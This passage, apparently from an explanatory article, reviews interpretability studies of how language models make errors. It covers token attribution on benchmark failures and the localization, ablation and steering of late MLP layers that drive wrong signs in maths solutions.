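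The labels are uncertain. Before discussing their criteria, the two researchers agreed on whether and how a failure was explained in 71% of IFEval cases, 50% of MATH cases and 47% of EvalPlus cases. After the discussion, they agreed on 88% of 34 EvalPlus cases, but they published no post-discussion figure for the other benchmarks.

Some of the patterns also follow from arithmetic. The scores roughly add up to the logit difference, which is positive for every chosen failure. The evidence for the wrong token must therefore outweigh the evidence against it, which makes it easy to find a relevant word with too little weight. Similarly, when larger Qwen3 models correct a mistake, their scores become more negative. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence of genuine improvement, but a negative logit difference would produce mostly negative scores anyway.

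For a more objective test, Tan and colleagues took 60 random failures from the four benchmarks and masked input tokens in order of their scores until the wrong token was no longer the model's top prediction.

| Method | Average tokens hidden | Wrong token displaced |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Ordinary gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

The scores therefore find tokens on which the error depends, and the choice between the two relevance rules matters little here. But the test counts any other output token as a success, even another wrong one, and has no random ranking for comparison. The sample included MATH failures, so a score can identify tokens that sustain an error even when no one can say what went wrong.

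In the 23 cases that the input scores didn't explain, the contributions to the final position usually changed most between layers 20 and 26 of 28. Tan and colleagues suggest that attempts to correct such errors should focus on the last six to eight layers. They didn't try this, but Agarwal and colleagues edited late layers in their study of sign errors.

### One wrong sign in a long calculation

The obvious foil for a sign error is the correct sign. In one of the determinant problems that Agarwal and colleagues studied, Qwen-2.5-72B calculated every number correctly but wrote one wrong sign, which turned −120 into +120 and changed the answer from 83 to 323.

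The study used two tasks, 4×4 determinants and integration by parts, and five models: Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), Mistral-Small (24 billion), Gemma-3 (27 billion), Llama-3.3 (70 billion) and Qwen-2.5 (72 billion). The final dataset had 1,528 sign errors and 1,725 correct signs at similar steps. The study used 1,000 of these cases to choose the layers and kept the rest for testing, with predictions written down in advance.

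For each case, they replayed the model's own solution up to the token before the sign and measured the written sign's lead:

lead = logit(sign the model wrote) − logit(the other sign)

On an error, this is the wrong sign's lead over the correct one. They applied the logit lens at every layer and found where the lead was largest. Among errors with a final lead of at least 2, the lead peaked in the last quarter of the network in 72% to 97% of determinant cases, depending on the model, and in 70% to 100% of integration cases. The lead mostly peaked late for correct signs too, so a late peak is typical of writing any sign, right or wrong.

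DLA identified a few MLP layers near the end. The lead is measured in favour of whichever sign the model wrote, so a layer that always favours minus scores positive when the model writes minus and negative when it writes plus. Agarwal and colleagues therefore scored the two groups of problems separately. The last two columns below split these averages the way swapping "Mary" and "John" separates a preference for the correct name from a fixed preference for "John". This split is only approximate because the two groups contain different problems.

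| Layer (determinant errors) | Wrote minus | Wrote plus | Fixed push to minus | Push to the written sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 58 | 2.18 | −0.98 | 1.58 | 0.60 |
| Qwen, layer 75 | 1.74 | −0.72 | 1.23 | 0.51 |
| Phi, layer 39 | 0.97 | 1.56 | −0.30 | 1.27 |
| Llama, layer 79 | 1.13 | 2.99 | −0.93 | 2.06 |
| Mistral, layer 39 | 0.18 | −0.14 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

Agarwal and colleagues call layers like those in Gemma and Qwen stamps, because they add a minus sign regardless of what the model writes. They call layers like those in Phi and Llama amplifiers, because they strengthen a choice the model has already made. Whether a layer is a stamp or an amplifier can depend on the task. For example, Gemma's layer 58 acts as an amplifier in integration problems.

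### Removing heads and layers

DLA was wrong in both directions for attention heads. Head 33 in Phi's layer 36 scored 2.89 on determinants and 3.99 on integration, higher than any other head or any MLP layer in that model. But removing it lowered the lead by only 0.46 and 0.23, and these effects disappeared when the researchers repeated the test.

The two late Gemma heads mentioned earlier, which have direct scores of about zero, are in layer 60. On integration errors in the first batch of data, removing one lowered the lead by 1.01 and removing the other raised it by 1.36. In the test data, the effects were −0.45 and +0.51. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that these heads act through later MLP blocks.

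Removing a single MLP layer also changed little. Outside Llama, no selected layer lowered the average lead on test errors by more than 0.63. Removing five selected layers together had a much larger effect in some models:

| Test errors | Average lead change, selected layers | Average lead change, random sets of five |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, integration | −7.09 | −0.29 |
| Llama, determinants | −4.25 | −0.67 |
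| Qwen, determinants | −2.52 | −0.42 |
| Gemma, determinants | −1.24 | +0.49 |
| Mistral, determinants | −0.32 | −0.23 |
| Phi, determinants | −0.19 | −2.70 |

This confirms that the located layers in Llama and Qwen jointly support the wrong sign. In Phi, the selected layers mattered less than random ones. Even removing the 15 MLP layers with the highest DLA scores lowered Phi's lead by only 1.34, compared with a median lead of 17.8. This is the compensation problem from single-component patching on a larger scale.

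### Steering the sign

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding or subtracting a direction in its activations. Agarwal and colleagues used the direction that DLA projects onto when it compares minus with plus. With d̂ for this direction at length 1, they changed the outputs h of two selected MLP layers to

h − α (h · d̂) d̂

At α = 1 this removes the layer's contribution along the direction, and at α = 3 it reverses and doubles that contribution. The table gives results at α = 3 for cases where the model had written a minus.

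| Model | Wrong minus flipped, determinants | Wrong minus flipped, integration | Correct minus flipped, determinants | Correct minus flipped, integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 39% | 54% | 59% | 37% |
| Mistral | 34% | 76% | 63% | 75% |
| Phi | 3% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama | 35% | 81% | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen | 28% | 37% | 42% | 0% |

A random direction of the same size flipped only one of 923 wrong signs, so the effect is specific to the contrast direction. But on determinants, the contrast direction flipped a larger share of correct minus signs than of wrong ones in every model except Phi. On integration, it also flipped many correct minus signs in Gemma, Mistral and Llama. We would expect this, because the contrast separates minus from plus and doesn't distinguish wrong minus signs from correct ones.

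Replacing activations did not repair mistakes any better. Agarwal and colleagues replaced a late layer's output on errors with its average output on correct solutions. When the correct solutions had the same written sign, this fixed only 8 of 189 errors at Llama's layer 79 and none at layer 77. The late layers behave much the same whether the sign is right or wrong, so the mistake presumably comes from what they receive from earlier layers.

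Phi's results are the main evidence for the paper's title. Its lead peaked late in 97% of determinant errors and 100% of integration errors, the highest shares of the five models, yet steering flipped almost none of these errors. Steering looks ineffective on Phi partly because this measure counts only flips. On wrongly written minus signs in determinants, steering lowered Phi's lead by 8.8 logits on average, more than in any other model. Mistral's lead fell by only 0.7, but 34% of its signs flipped because its leads were already small. Editing one layer of Phi at α = 12 did flip 29 of 40 integration errors.

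The DLA scores also partly showed Phi's resistance. On the test determinants, its two steered layers contributed 1.67 and 1.16 to the lead. If later layers don't respond, subtracting three times their sum should lower the lead by about 8.5. The measured fall on errors with a positive lead was 8.0, less than half of the typical lead. For Llama, the same estimate is 8.4 and the measured fall was 7.2. The size of the contributions relative to the lead was a useful indication of whether the sign would flip, but the layer where the lead peaks didn't predict it.

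### Locating, explaining and correcting

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, similarly found that locating a stored fact barely helped predict which layer to edit to change it. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, used activation patching to find the layers that carried each fact, and then edited the weights of one MLP layer to replace it. At layer 6, the editing method's default, the correlation between the patching effect and the edit's success was −0.13. Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the patching effects raised this to only 94.8%.

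A successful edit doesn't identify the mechanism either. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that steering along a direction shows a way to control behaviour, but that more evidence is needed to claim the model itself uses that direction. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), editing very few dimensions of a model's internal state could redirect its computation on two tasks. Removing a single attention connection eliminated 94% of the effect on one task, but on the other, no component accounted for more than 24%, and a route of four connections accounted for 68.7%.

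Tan and colleagues study varied failures and can often name the prompt words that favoured an error, but they don't identify the heads or neurons responsible. Agarwal and colleagues identify layers and test them on thousands of cases, but only for one type of error. Their contrast also does more to explain how a model writes a minus sign than why that sign is wrong.

The masking and steering results don't show that a model goes on to finish the task correctly. Agarwal and colleagues scored steering at the sign token because full solutions at high doses often ended without a readable answer. Tan and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of recovery, because they selected only cases where replacing the wrong token with the alternative put the answer back on a correct path.
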